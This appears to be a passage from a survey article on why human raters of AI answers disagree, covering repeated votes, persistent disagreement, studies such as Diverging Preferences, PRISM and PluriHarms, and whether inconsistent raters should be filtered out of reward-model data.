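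They tested the rule in a simulation of 360 pairs of answers, 120 for each of the three actions, with a threshold of 0.15 for both τ and α. Pairs to denoise had τ and α of 0.02, pairs to personalise had τ of 0.35, and pairs to query had α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of average preferences, so forced votes could not distinguish them.

Each pair received 512 forced votes, plus between 2 and 64 repeated votes and the same number of votes with the option. With forced votes alone, the simulation always denoised, which is right for a third of the pairs. Adding repeated votes identified the pairs to personalise, but those to query and those to denoise could not be told apart. Adding votes with the option identified the pairs to query, but the other two groups could not be told apart. The simulation reliably recovered all three actions only when it had both repeated votes and votes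 with the option.

The simulation used no human data and trained no reward model. It generated votes from the same assumptions as the proofs, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show that people behave as assumed.

### When repeated votes mislead

The formula for τ requires a rater's second vote to be independent of the first, given the rater's type. This assumption fails if raters remember their first vote and repeat it. Suppose every rater votes by coin toss, so true persistent disagreement is zero. If half of them repeat their first vote from memory, only 25% of all raters will change their answer, instead of 50%. The formula then gives τ = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, and a developer relying on it would personalise the assistant to fit noise.

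In the earlier example, if half the raters had repeated their vote from memory, the observed 10% would correspond to a true rate of 20%, and τ would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. A longer delay between votes reduces the effect of memory, but it gives raters more time to learn something or change their minds, which the formula counts as noise.

Even a perfect measurement of persistent disagreement would not show that the disagreement is valid. A rater who wrongly believes a drug is safe will choose the dangerous answer every time, and one who misread the guidelines will repeat the same mistake. Saravanan and colleagues say that stable differences may come from nuisances such as different scoring criteria, and not from different values. In these cases, a developer who applied the rule mechanically would personalise when it would be better to correct the rater.

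Valid disagreement can also be unstable. If each rater judging the potassium answers pictures a doctor on one occasion and a patient on another, raters will often contradict themselves and τ will be close to zero. A developer following the rule will then denoise, even though the best answer depends on who is asking. Repeated votes reveal hidden context only when it stays the same for each rater, as values and habits usually do. To catch context that changes between occasions, a developer would have to ask raters whom they had in mind, or tell them whom to picture.

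### How many repeats reveal strength of preference

Two votes per rater are enough to measure persistent disagreement, but not to determine which answer has the higher average utility. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many votes per rater that requires. They consider ranking language models, but the same mathematics applies to answers. As in the distortion results, they assume that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model on each task, so the consistency of a user's repeated votes shows how strongly that user prefers one option to the other.

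Let p be the chance that a particular user chooses A. The difference in utility between A and B for that user is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals the infinite sum

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Each $p^k$ is the chance that A wins k votes in a row, so k votes from the same user can estimate it. A single vote per user gives only the first term, 2p − 1, which is why a dataset of single votes can favor the wrong answer. Two votes per user also give the average of p² across users, which is the extra information needed for τ. Average utility also depends on all the higher powers, but these matter less as k grows.

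The number of votes needed from each user on the same comparison therefore grows slowly, in proportion to ln(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. With fewer votes, two populations can produce identical data but have opposite rankings.

The most obvious method does much worse. It estimates each user's utility difference separately, limits each estimate to the possible range, and averages the estimates. If a user's true difference is at the top of the range, errors can only make the estimate too low, and adding users does not remove that bias. The number of repeats this method needs grows at least in proportion to 1/Δ², so a gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many. Aiyer and Shao's better methods correct the bias and need only a fixed number of extra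 repeats.

One of these methods chooses at random how often to repeat each comparison. Most users vote only a few times, and the method gives extra weight to the rare longer runs of votes. In simulations it needed between 1 and 2.24 votes per user on average, even as the gap Δ shrank from 0.06 to 0.002. The number of users still grows roughly with 1/Δ², so detecting a small gap still takes many users.

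Existing datasets rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. They used a later set of LM Arena votes to build a more realistic test, with five models and 30 groups of prompts. The better methods still performed well when the researchers made the mix of prompts harder, while the obvious method needed many more repeats. But they simulated the repeated votes, so this test does not show how real users would answer a second time.

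The approach also depends heavily on the link between consistency and strength of feeling, which Aiyer and Shao assume is known and the same for everyone. In practice, a decisive person would appear to care more than a hesitant one, and someone who repeats a vote from memory would appear to care a great deal. The low-income students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant would gain influence only if they were more consistent than their classmates.

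### More items or more raters

Every repeated vote uses money that could have paid for a new item or a new rater. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) examines a related choice: whether a developer with a fixed number of ratings should collect a few on each of many items or many on each of a few items. The researchers, from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, studied test data for comparing two AI models rather than training data for a reward model.

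They fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. For each item, it generated human ratings, ratings from a model A that matched the human pattern, and ratings from a model B with added noise. They then varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, and checked how reliably a statistical test detected that A was better.

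The best balance between more items and more raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When the score was agreement with the majority vote, adding items usually helped more than adding raters. For toxic comments, a statistically significant result then took at least 2,500 ratings, and one rating on each of 2,500 comments worked best. When the score compared the whole spread of ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough, and about eight comments with 120 ratings each worked best. For chatbot safety, the majority-vote score required 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation, and the score based on the whole spread required 500, with 80 per conversation.

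In every dataset, at least one scoring method gave a significant result with 1,000 ratings or fewer, usually with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reported a similar result from earlier simulations, in which as many as 100 ratings per item could make better use of a fixed budget than fewer.

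The advice to use more than ten raters does not always apply. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the clearest significance test, the best number of raters for comparing spreads was usually between one and ten. Their simulated model B also had the same proportion of noise on every item, whereas a real model may fail only on certain topics, and a test with eight comments would probably miss those topics. The researchers did not check their results on newly collected ratings because their laboratory could not afford to collect them.

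A larger crowd cannot replace repeated votes by the same people. A hundred raters who each vote once give a precise estimate of how often people disagree with each other, but no information about how often they would disagree with themselves. Estimating that requires a dataset that records which ratings came from the same person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that public benchmarks often leave this information out. It also finds that allowing for differences between raters increases the number of ratings a reliable comparison needs.

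## Studies of preference data: why raters disagree

Few preference datasets contain repeated votes by the same person, so researchers have looked for other evidence of why raters disagree. They study the answers that divided the raters, ask the raters for reasons, or search for patterns in each rater's labels.

### Two datasets with every rater's vote

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets that include each rater's individual judgement. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with AI assistants.

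MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers and 189 raters. Four raters compared each pair and either called a tie or said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs and roughly 1,000 raters. Three to five raters scored each answer separately on a five-point scale, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores, counting a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

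The researchers found diverging preferences, where raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, far below the 0.843 that *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports after filtering. The public release of HelpSteer2 understates disagreement because it leaves out items with high disagreement, which the researchers put back.

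The two rates are not directly comparable, because the rating forms differed and four raters have more chances to disagree than three. Serious splits, in which some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other, made up 15% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref.

Raters can disagree often through error alone, so a high rate of disagreement doesn't show that the disagreement is valid. Suppose one answer in every pair were truly better and each of four raters independently picked the wrong one 12% of the time. The raters would split on about 40% of pairs, close to the rate in MultiPref.

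### Ten causes in four classes

To find out what lay behind the splits, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes:

| Class | What the raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Which of several valid readings of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
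| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
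| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified prompt, the user told the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In an example of disagreement about length, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

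Another user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. One answer discussed the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other explained only the general idea. As with the potassium answers, which one is better depends on what the reader already knows.

Refusals are much more common in the MultiPref column, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

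The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2 because a pair could have several causes, with an average of about 1.6. The necklace answers, for instance, might differ in both format and length.

Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they agreed on the causes. Cohen's kappa, which counts only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts overlapping sets as partial agreement was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The coders agreed well beyond chance, but they still often differed over why the raters had disagreed. The samples were also small enough that, with 100 pairs, a figure such as 38% could be off by nearly ten points in either direction.

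### Individual leanings or mistakes

The study's main conclusion is that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than rater error. It reports that factors such as length, technical level or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. The researchers' later experiments with reward models and AI judges build on this finding.

The evidence supports only the weaker claim that, in most contested pairs, the answers differed in ways reasonable people could disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers, not from raters' reports. Their list also has no category for rater mistakes, since the errors class covers mistakes in the AI's answers. If a tired rater clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the coders would still have seen a large difference in length. The coding therefore could not measure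 how much of the disagreement was noise.

The researchers coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so coders would probably have found many length differences in pairs that all the raters agreed on, too. Coding a sample of those pairs the same way would show which differences are more common when raters disagree.

Raters' explanations are a partial check on what drives their preferences. The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* justified each preference in writing, and a language model sorted the justifications. Stylistic factors such as politeness appeared in only 5.9% of them. But that category did not include length, and the guidelines told raters to focus on substance, so they may have played down style. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 31.2% of justifications matched keywords for length, 49.4% for correctness and 49.5% for coherence.

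Correctness is more prominent in these justifications than in the list of causes, where errors account for 14% and 24%. The two findings are compatible because the justifications cover all preferences, while the list covers only contested ones. Raters have reason to agree about an obvious mistake and are more likely to disagree about length and format.

Creative writing leaves the most room for taste, and *Diverging Preferences* found that raters often disagreed about it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote mostly reflects which raters happened to take part.

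### Checking whether a label can be defended

A more direct way to recognise valid disagreement is to ask raters for their reasons and then check whether those reasons are sound. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) did this for natural language inference, the task in the earlier example about advances in electronics. Raters read a text and decide whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither.

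Four raters with training in linguistics labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each rater judged all 1,933 label-reason pairs, including their own, on whether the reason made sense for the label. The pairs were shown without names. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

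In one item, the text said that the Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people, and raters had to judge whether it followed that the Jesuits had helped to convert them. One rater marked the statement as following from the text, but gave a reason about a speaker who does not understand, which seems to belong to a different item. All four raters later rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it.

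The second example is less clear. The text said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters noted that the text gives no maximum price. Another saw a contradiction between cents and dollars but withdrew that label in the second round. The study therefore counts the label as an error, even though two colleagues, half the group, accepted it.

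Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 were errors. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. An item normally needs at least one label, so about a third of the labels beyond the first were errors. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, though removing labels that people reject tends to raise agreement anyway. The items came from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed, so these proportions probably don't apply to ordinary data.

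Labels that few raters chose were more likely to be wrong, but most were still defensible. When the researchers ranked labels by how few of the four raters had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors, so discarding all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than mistakes. Ranking labels by the other raters' second-round judgements found 47 errors in the top 100, and using GPT-4, which also read the reasons, found 46.

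Having experts write and review reasons is expensive. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both tasks on the same 500 items. Each item had three possible labels, and before the review the models gave reasons for nearly all of them. The best setup ranked errors less accurately than GPT-4 had when it judged the human reasons. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

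Zuo and colleagues also trained small models to predict how 100 other people had labelled similar items. Removing the labels that the human raters had identified as errors made the predictions worse. Removing those that the language models had identified improved one measure of accuracy, but usually did not improve the match to the full spread of votes. This is a doubtful test of whether the removed labels were errors, because the 100 people presumably made mistakes too, and a model has to reproduce those mistakes to predict their votes well.

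*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses a simpler check. Two people and a language model labelled each sample independently, and anyone who disagreed with the model then read its reasoning. At least one person disagreed with the model on 8.14% of samples. In about half of these cases (4.37% of samples), everyone who had disagreed then admitted a mistake. In the rest (3.77%), at least one person still disagreed, and the researchers discarded the sample. But the procedure didn't let the model revise its label, and some people may have deferred to it because its explanation was fluent.

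Comparisons of AI answers would be harder to check in this way. Natural language inference asks raters a narrow question with three possible labels, so some reasons clearly fail to support the label chosen. When comparing two answers, raters can defend almost any choice by saying "it was shorter" or "it felt warmer". The check would work best when a reason depends on a fact. For example, a rater who chose an answer for its accuracy could withdraw that choice after learning that the answer gave a wrong date.

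### Finding a rater's rules in their labels

Raters may also give reasons that don't match how they decided. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they make decisions. The researchers fitted a simple model to each rater's labels instead of asking for reasons. Each model is a set of rules such as "unsafe if the user does this and the assistant does that". In tests on labels from AI judges, models of this kind correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of new labels.

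The researchers applied the method to 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They first compared each person's rules with rules fitted to expert labels, which revealed misread tasks and unclear policy. They then compared rules fitted to the majority labels of different demographic groups, which revealed different priorities:

- **Misread task.** Some raters called an answer unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the assistant responded safely. The task was to judge only the assistant's answer.
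- **Unclear policy.** Some raters objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not settle whether changing the subject was good enough.
- **Different priorities.** In a conversation about a flat Earth, Millennial raters tended to consider a friendly change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

A developer can respond to these causes of disagreement with better training for raters, a clearer policy, or a discussion of whose view should count. Having the same raters vote again would not distinguish the causes, because a rater who misreads the task will probably misread it again.

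The method still requires someone to read the rules and decide which kind of disagreement they reveal. Each published example of a difference between groups comes from a single conversation. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using a person's demographic group to predict their judgements.

### Several acceptable answers at once

Raters who must pick one of two answers can appear to disagree even when they would all accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, removed this forced choice when they asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI answers to questions about local culture, language, religion and politics. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers. Three people marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason, and they could accept any number of the answers, from none to all three.

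For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three raters. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted answer would discard the others. For example, on a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted practical workplace advice, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits.

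The 79% figure follows mostly from how readily raters accepted answers, so it does not show an effect of different cultural perspectives. Raters accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. When the researchers required all three raters to accept an answer, the share fell to 21.5%, compared with about 18% under random acceptance.

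The study design also encouraged participants to accept answers. Participants were told that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many as they liked. The prompts covered topics on which Malaysians' views differ, and the sample was small. Chua and colleagues present the work as a demonstration that the problem can occur, not as an estimate for Malaysia.

In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one of the three answers. A standard rating form would have recorded only which answer the participant chose, not that a rejected answer was also acceptable.

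### Would better instructions remove the disagreement?

Some of this disagreement looks avoidable, since guidelines could specify how long answers should be, when to use headings and what to do with an ambiguous request. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they personally think, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views.

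In prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should fix the problem. In descriptive annotation, the disagreement may be a real difference of opinion that the dataset is supposed to record. Raters still make mistakes, but these are harder to find because there is no correct label to compare with.

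To test how much instructions matter, the researchers divided 60 people into three groups and gave all of them the same 200 Twitter posts:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition made no clear difference. Dataset creators can record raters' own views or have raters apply one view consistently. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they advise choosing one, because otherwise the data do neither well. Many preference datasets have this problem, since developers often ask which answer is better and give little further guidance.

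People cannot keep very detailed guidelines in mind. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested definitions of harmful content that ran to hundreds of lines. In 30% of 392 conversations, three people who had the full definition of non-violent crime did not all agree on whether the user had harmful intent. Three language models with the same document did not all agree in 8%. For hate speech, a narrower category, the figures were 2.3% for people and 1.4% for models.

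Berlin and Swanda examined cases where most people disagreed with most models, and found that people had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the rules. Much of the human disagreement was therefore error. This is good evidence for using detailed instructions, and AI judges that apply them, when a developer has a policy to enforce.

The main reply is that raters can agree on a policy that is wrong for the people who use the assistant. If a guideline requires raters to prefer the shorter answer about necklaces, they will agree, but some users will still want the longer one. The disagreement has moved from the raters to the people who write the guidelines. One advantage of this, which Röttger and colleagues emphasise, is that others can read the guidelines and challenge them.

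Guidelines also leave gaps, and their principles can conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. But a list of possible illnesses may be both accurate and frightening. Raters who accept all three principles can still choose different answers because they rank the principles differently. A developer could prescribe a ranking, but that would also be a value judgment. Oesterling and colleagues likewise observe that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means deciding whose interpretation prevails.

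*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that clear labelling rules improved reward models on every benchmark it used, but that even trained raters kept finding pairs that were ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context. We can learn little about such pairs from these gains, because the test pairs the paper reviewed had a strong preference signal.

Instructions can also supply missing context instead of telling raters what to prefer. A rule that favors plain language would make raters agree on the potassium answers, but doctors would then get the wrong answer. Telling raters that a patient is asking would also make them agree, and the label would remain correct as long as the reward model received the same information.

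## Studies of repeated ratings: whether raters agree with themselves

Raters' reasons and the patterns in their labels can show what a disagreement is about, but not whether raters would give the same answers if asked again. To find out, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for repeated and near-repeated items. They argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a preference at all.

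### Answers without opinions

Their argument starts from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results a great deal.

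Psychologists describe a different problem, in which people do care about a question but form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. These constructed preferences can depend on wording. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. The preferences can also depend on how people are asked to answer, since some people choose A over B but then give B the higher score.

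Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into four types of response, each with its own test and treatment:

| Type | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater's scores for the same item vary widely, and the item gives no plausible basis for a preference | Exclude the rating or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Scores change with the wording, or with which of several reasonable criteria the rater has in mind | Ask better questions, such as one per criterion, and interpret the ratings with caution |
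| Measurement artefact | Scores make no sense for the content, such as a high score for an answer that only repeats the prompt | Fix the form or instructions, or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Scores stay similar over time and across wordings, and fit the rater's other views | Train on it, and represent the differences between raters |

The first two types can produce the same scores, so without an "I can't choose" option, researchers cannot tell them apart from repeated ratings. The two datasets contain only scores on a scale, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to judge from the content whether a preference was plausible.

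### Similar prompts, different scores

The first dataset is PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The second is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

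Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 106 of the 240 cases, raters scored that more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected a careful rater to do.

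The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Here, 47 of 281 ratings (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different technical terms.

The reactor wording seems to have influenced many raters, since the average score was 80 for one version and 65 for the other. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. Increases and decreases cancelled out, so the changes look more like random variation or differences in interpretation than a shared reaction to the wording. These two prompts also may not have been equivalent, because only one said that the flaws should not be exploited. Nobody scored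 the same prompt twice, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much scores would have varied with no change in wording.

### The 44 exact repeats

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues returned to PRISM and kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. Of the 44 that remained, they classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

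In one example, a user wrote "Hello", the assistant replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and a single person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain these scores, so they called them non-attitudes. Another person scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive.

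The 57% depends heavily on how the researchers coded the content. They coded all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases. They coded none of the other 18 that way, and these covered matters of opinion, contested values and tasks such as writing a story. This pattern follows almost directly from the coding question, which was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. It provides no evidence of non-attitudes on questions of value, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most, and only four of the 44 cases concerned such questions.

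PRISM's rating form may also explain some of the contradictions. After the first message in a conversation, people saw two replies from the same model side by side, so identical replies could have appeared together instead of on separate occasions. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at exactly 50, the slider's starting position. A person who saw the same reply twice might have moved only one of the sliders. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a score of 50, and "Hello" is one of the four. If people did leave a slider unmoved, the form needs fixing, and the scores are weak evidence of whether they had a preference.

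### Filtering out the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would end up with. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

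They then simulated panels of five raters, using a majority vote to decide whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

The detailed results suggest a figure lower than the headline one. Keeping only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The headline figure probably adds the two, which gives 28 flips, or 18.7% of 150. Any change of panel would probably flip some labels, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

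The more consistent raters also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable ratings bias the labels towards permissiveness. If so, filtering would correct the bias.

However, the formula measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme. Those prompts differ in how harmful they are, so scores can vary without the rater contradicting themselves. Suppose three prompts about children range from a parent's innocent question to a request that would help an abuser. One rater scores them 10, 50 and 95, and another scores them 85, 90 and 95. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater counts as more consistent on this theme, although the first has paid more attention to what each prompt asks. Filtering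 could therefore remove people who judge requests by their details, and with them a more permissive view of what is harmful.

Age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency, so this filter probably would not single out a demographic group. But this does not show the permissive ratings were mistakes. A better test would measure consistency with exact repeats and check whether permissive raters still contradict themselves more often.

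No experiment has yet shown that such filtering improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. There is some evidence that unstable labels could harm a reward model without the developer noticing. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two models by less than one percentage point. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. The close-comparison test exaggerates the effect of indecisive raters, because it reversed every close label, while a rater who guesses would get only about half of them wrong.

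### A retest after three days

A more direct way to measure consistency is to deliberately ask people to rate the same items again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer used personal information and the other did not. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

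Raters preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". In the rest, raters either reversed their preference or switched to "about the same".

A rate of 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, since differing assumptions about the user, a common source of hidden context, should have played little part. Their needs may have changed in three days, though, and the sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 68% could be off by about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance.

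The researchers nevertheless decided to test their reward model only on the clear preferences. It predicted 72.8% of these correctly, which they describe as approaching the raters' own consistency of 73.9%. That consistency rate is not necessarily the highest accuracy a model could reach. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability q each time, they agree with themselves with probability

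$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For this to equal 0.739, q must be about 0.85. Ignoring ties, a perfect model would be right about 85% of the time if people were equally unsure about every pair. If they were certain about roughly half the pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would be right only 74% of the time. We can't tell from the retest which of these is closer to the truth.

The 68% isn't comparable with the 73% agreement between different InstructGPT contractors, because the two projects used different people, questions and rating scales. Comparing them would suggest that people agree with themselves no more than they agree with others, and so have no persistent disagreement. The formula for persistent disagreement needs both rates from the same pairs of answers, and in the retest each participant judged only their own pairs.

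### Swapped choices

Wu tested 50 people using a different method, taken from psychology experiments on "choice blindness". After participants picked the better of two AI answers, the next page asked them to explain their choice but sometimes showed the answer they had rejected instead. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which was inaccurate, as "specific and accurate".

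Wu concludes that raters construct their preferences while rating. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than a retest would be, because participants never chose again between the two original answers. They may have had a good reason for their first choice and then forgotten the unfamiliar text, or trusted what the page showed over their own memory. Some participants who reported no swaps during the task described them in a questionnaire afterward.

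The result is more worrying for studies that rely on raters' written explanations, because people's explanations for choices they had not made were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of why a rater chose an answer.

### What consistency checks miss

Repeated ratings from the same person cannot reveal a consistent misreading, or show that raters interpret an ambiguous criterion differently. Suppose three people rate answers for helpfulness. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third practical. Each would give the same ratings every time, but the three would often disagree with one another.

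Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, because the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest using a statistical method from psychological testing to find items that otherwise similar groups answer differently. If the problem is the word "helpful", the remedy is to ask separately about information, support and practical value.

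Röttger and colleagues distinguish between asking raters to apply guidelines and asking them to give their own views. Whether a rater who rewards sympathy has made a mistake depends on which of these the rater was asked to do.

### How much disagreement is meaningful

Li and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in PluriHarms. They see disagreement about harm as a meaningful signal because raters' traits, and how those traits interact with a prompt's content, help predict the scores. Raters' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the model allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Disagreement that traits don't explain isn't necessarily noise, because people can hold firm views that their age or politics don't predict.

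*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically separates several sources of variation in labels. In its case study, disagreement came mainly from stable tendencies of individual raters, and certain pairs of raters also consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. This is some evidence that the disagreement was not random error, but raters could still have been making consistent misreadings.

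These findings can be reconciled with those of Ghafouri and colleagues. The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because one person had given the same answer very different scores, not of all ratings or of cases in which different people disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. If, for illustration, one in five repeated ratings were inconsistent, as among the similar pairs in PRISM, and 57% of those were non-attitudes, identified non-attitudes would make up about 11% of repeated ratings. The true share could be higher, because people without an opinion sometimes give similar scores twice by chance.

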